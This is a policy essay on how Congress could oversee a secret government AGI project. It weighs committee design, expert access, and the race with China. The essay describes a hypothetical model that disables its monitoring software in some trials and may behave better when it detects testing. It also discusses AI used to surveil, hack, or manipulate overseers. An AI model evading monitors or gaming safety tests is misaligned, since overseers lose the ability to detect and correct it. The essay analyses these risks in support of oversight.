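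Independent experts would be scarce because the project might hire or draft most of the people who understand the best models. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill to test them thoroughly, but the committee would be overseeing the NSA. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Those groups could help a committee too, if their staff got clearances, though METR has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

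Committee staff who were short of time would be tempted to have an AI system read the project's files. If the project supplied that system, they would be relying on the program under investigation to summarize the evidence against it. Senate staff faced a milder version of this problem when they searched CIA files with the CIA's own tool. Even Hastings-Woodhouse's risk estimators could use the project's models to forecast its dangers, with the board's approval. A rival company's model would be safer, unless the two models had the same faults or the rival had joined the project.

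The race with China would make doubts about the project look disloyal. This is the least new of the differences, since the Joint Committee was keenest on the hydrogen bomb just after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Senators can still question the race in public. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 17 Democrats urged Trump to seek an AI safety agreement with China and consider a mutual pause. Members of a cleared committee would find this harder, because their evidence about China's progress would come from the intelligence agencies, one of which might be running the project.

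Companies in the project could lose far more from a pause than a satellite maker loses from a canceled contract, so committee members' shares in those companies and campaign donations from them would be a greater threat to the committee's independence.

The most troubling difference is that officials could use the AI against the people overseeing the project. A capable model could search aides' phone records for a suspected leaker, break into a committee's network or work out which arguments would sway each member. It could also replace employees who might refuse an order or warn a committee. In 2004 President Bush changed his surveillance program because senior officials prepared to resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden warn that leaders could rely on AI systems loyal to them personally instead of on such officials.

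### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

A secret AGI project would start with many more informed critics than the Atomic Energy Commission had, because anyone can test the models that AI companies sell, and thousands of people outside government have worked on them. Legislators in 1950 had no such access to a weaker version of the atomic bomb. Large data centers are also hard to hide. The encryption findings became public within months, whereas most members of the intelligence committees did not learn of the CIA's interrogations for four years.

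This advantage would shrink as the secret models pulled ahead of the public ones. Inspecting AI is also harder in one respect than inspecting nuclear material. Inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a forbidden computation leaves no such physical trace. Committee members touring a data center would learn almost nothing about what its computers were doing.

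There is also a case for leaving politicians out. Few of them can judge a safety case, and a committee that delays a project for bad reasons might hand the lead to China. VandeHei compared the NSA's reviews to a secret regime but called the cooperation between officials and companies "smart, proactive thinking". That cooperation gave the NSA time to prepare its advice before anyone outside could exploit the news. But the risk of exploitation justifies withholding only the technical details, so officials could still have told both intelligence committees that the weaknesses existed.

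I think experts should judge whether a test was sound. How much danger the country should accept to stay ahead is a political choice, and a president who wants the project to succeed should not make it alone.

### A failed safety test

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a secret AGI project, and its new model fails a safety test. In 3 of 1,000 trials the model switches off the software that monitors it, and the project's rules allow no such failures. Engineers retrain it and run 300 more trials without a failure. The director wants to go ahead with a larger, three-month training run. The director says that a full investigation would also take three months and that China is only four months behind.

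The clean retest is only weak evidence that the retraining worked. If the retraining had changed nothing, the chance of no failures in 300 trials would still be 0.997^300, or about 41 percent. The engineers would need about 1,000 clean trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent. If 300 trials take three days, another 700 would take a week. Even 1,000 clean trials would not be conclusive if the model could distinguish tests from real use and behave better during tests, a possibility that Hastings-Woodhouse takes seriously.

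Under present rules, the agency should inform both intelligence committees. The Gang of Eight exception would not apply, because training a model is not a covert action, but it did not apply to the NSA's surveillance either. In practice, officials might brief only the committees' leaders for an hour and tell them, truthfully, that the model failed a test, that engineers fixed it and that the retest was clean. If the Pentagon ran the project as a special access program, its reports would go to the defense committees, and the defense secretary could limit the most sensitive information to their leaders.

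The leaders could question the director, the agency's inspector general and any of their own staff the agency had admitted to the program. They could not show the results to an outside expert without permission. They could demand documents or hold a closed hearing, but the director would not need their consent to continue the run, and the request would really go to the president. To stop the run, Congress would have to pass a law, probably over a veto, or add a limit to the next annual authorization act, and the run might be over by then.

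Each of the main devices would change part of this:

- Term limits would do little within three months. They might replace a member who had approved the last four models, but the newcomer might not know to ask how many trials the engineers had run.
- Appointment rules would matter if the chair wanted a delay. A House chair whom the Speaker could not remove without a vote would risk less by demanding one.
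- A minority subpoena power would let the other party demand the trial records. The agency could still stall for three months, and neither party might use the power if both feared losing to China. A lone dissenter could at least write an objection for whoever reviewed the next model.
- A technically trained aide chosen by a member could see that 300 trials were too few. The member could then ask for one more week of testing, which the director would find much harder to refuse than three months. The aide would need the trial records as well as the briefing.
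- Wider access would let all 100 senators read the test report, and some would surely object. They could attach a condition to a spending bill if one happened to be moving. Without aides who could read the report, though, most would depend on the same reassuring summary.
- Financial rules would teach members nothing about the test, but they would remove one reason to accept the director's word, since a pause could lower the value of a member's shares.

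Even with all six devices in place, the larger run would go ahead unless Congress acted in time. Congress could give itself more time by forbidding the project to spend money on a larger run until 30 days after the committee received the full results. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes does not prevent this, because Congress would still have to pass a law to stop the run and the committee could not block it alone. But 30 days would use up a quarter of the claimed four-month lead. A shorter wait, extended if the committee found the testing inadequate, would use up less of it.

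Hastings-Woodhouse's board would also reverse the default, so that the run could not proceed without approval. If four of the board's five members had to approve it, two doubters could delay it until the engineers finished the other 700 trials. The committee could then read the board's votes and dissents, question members privately and find out whether the director had withheld anything. The committee might still conclude that the run should continue, for example if a badly designed test had caused the three failures.
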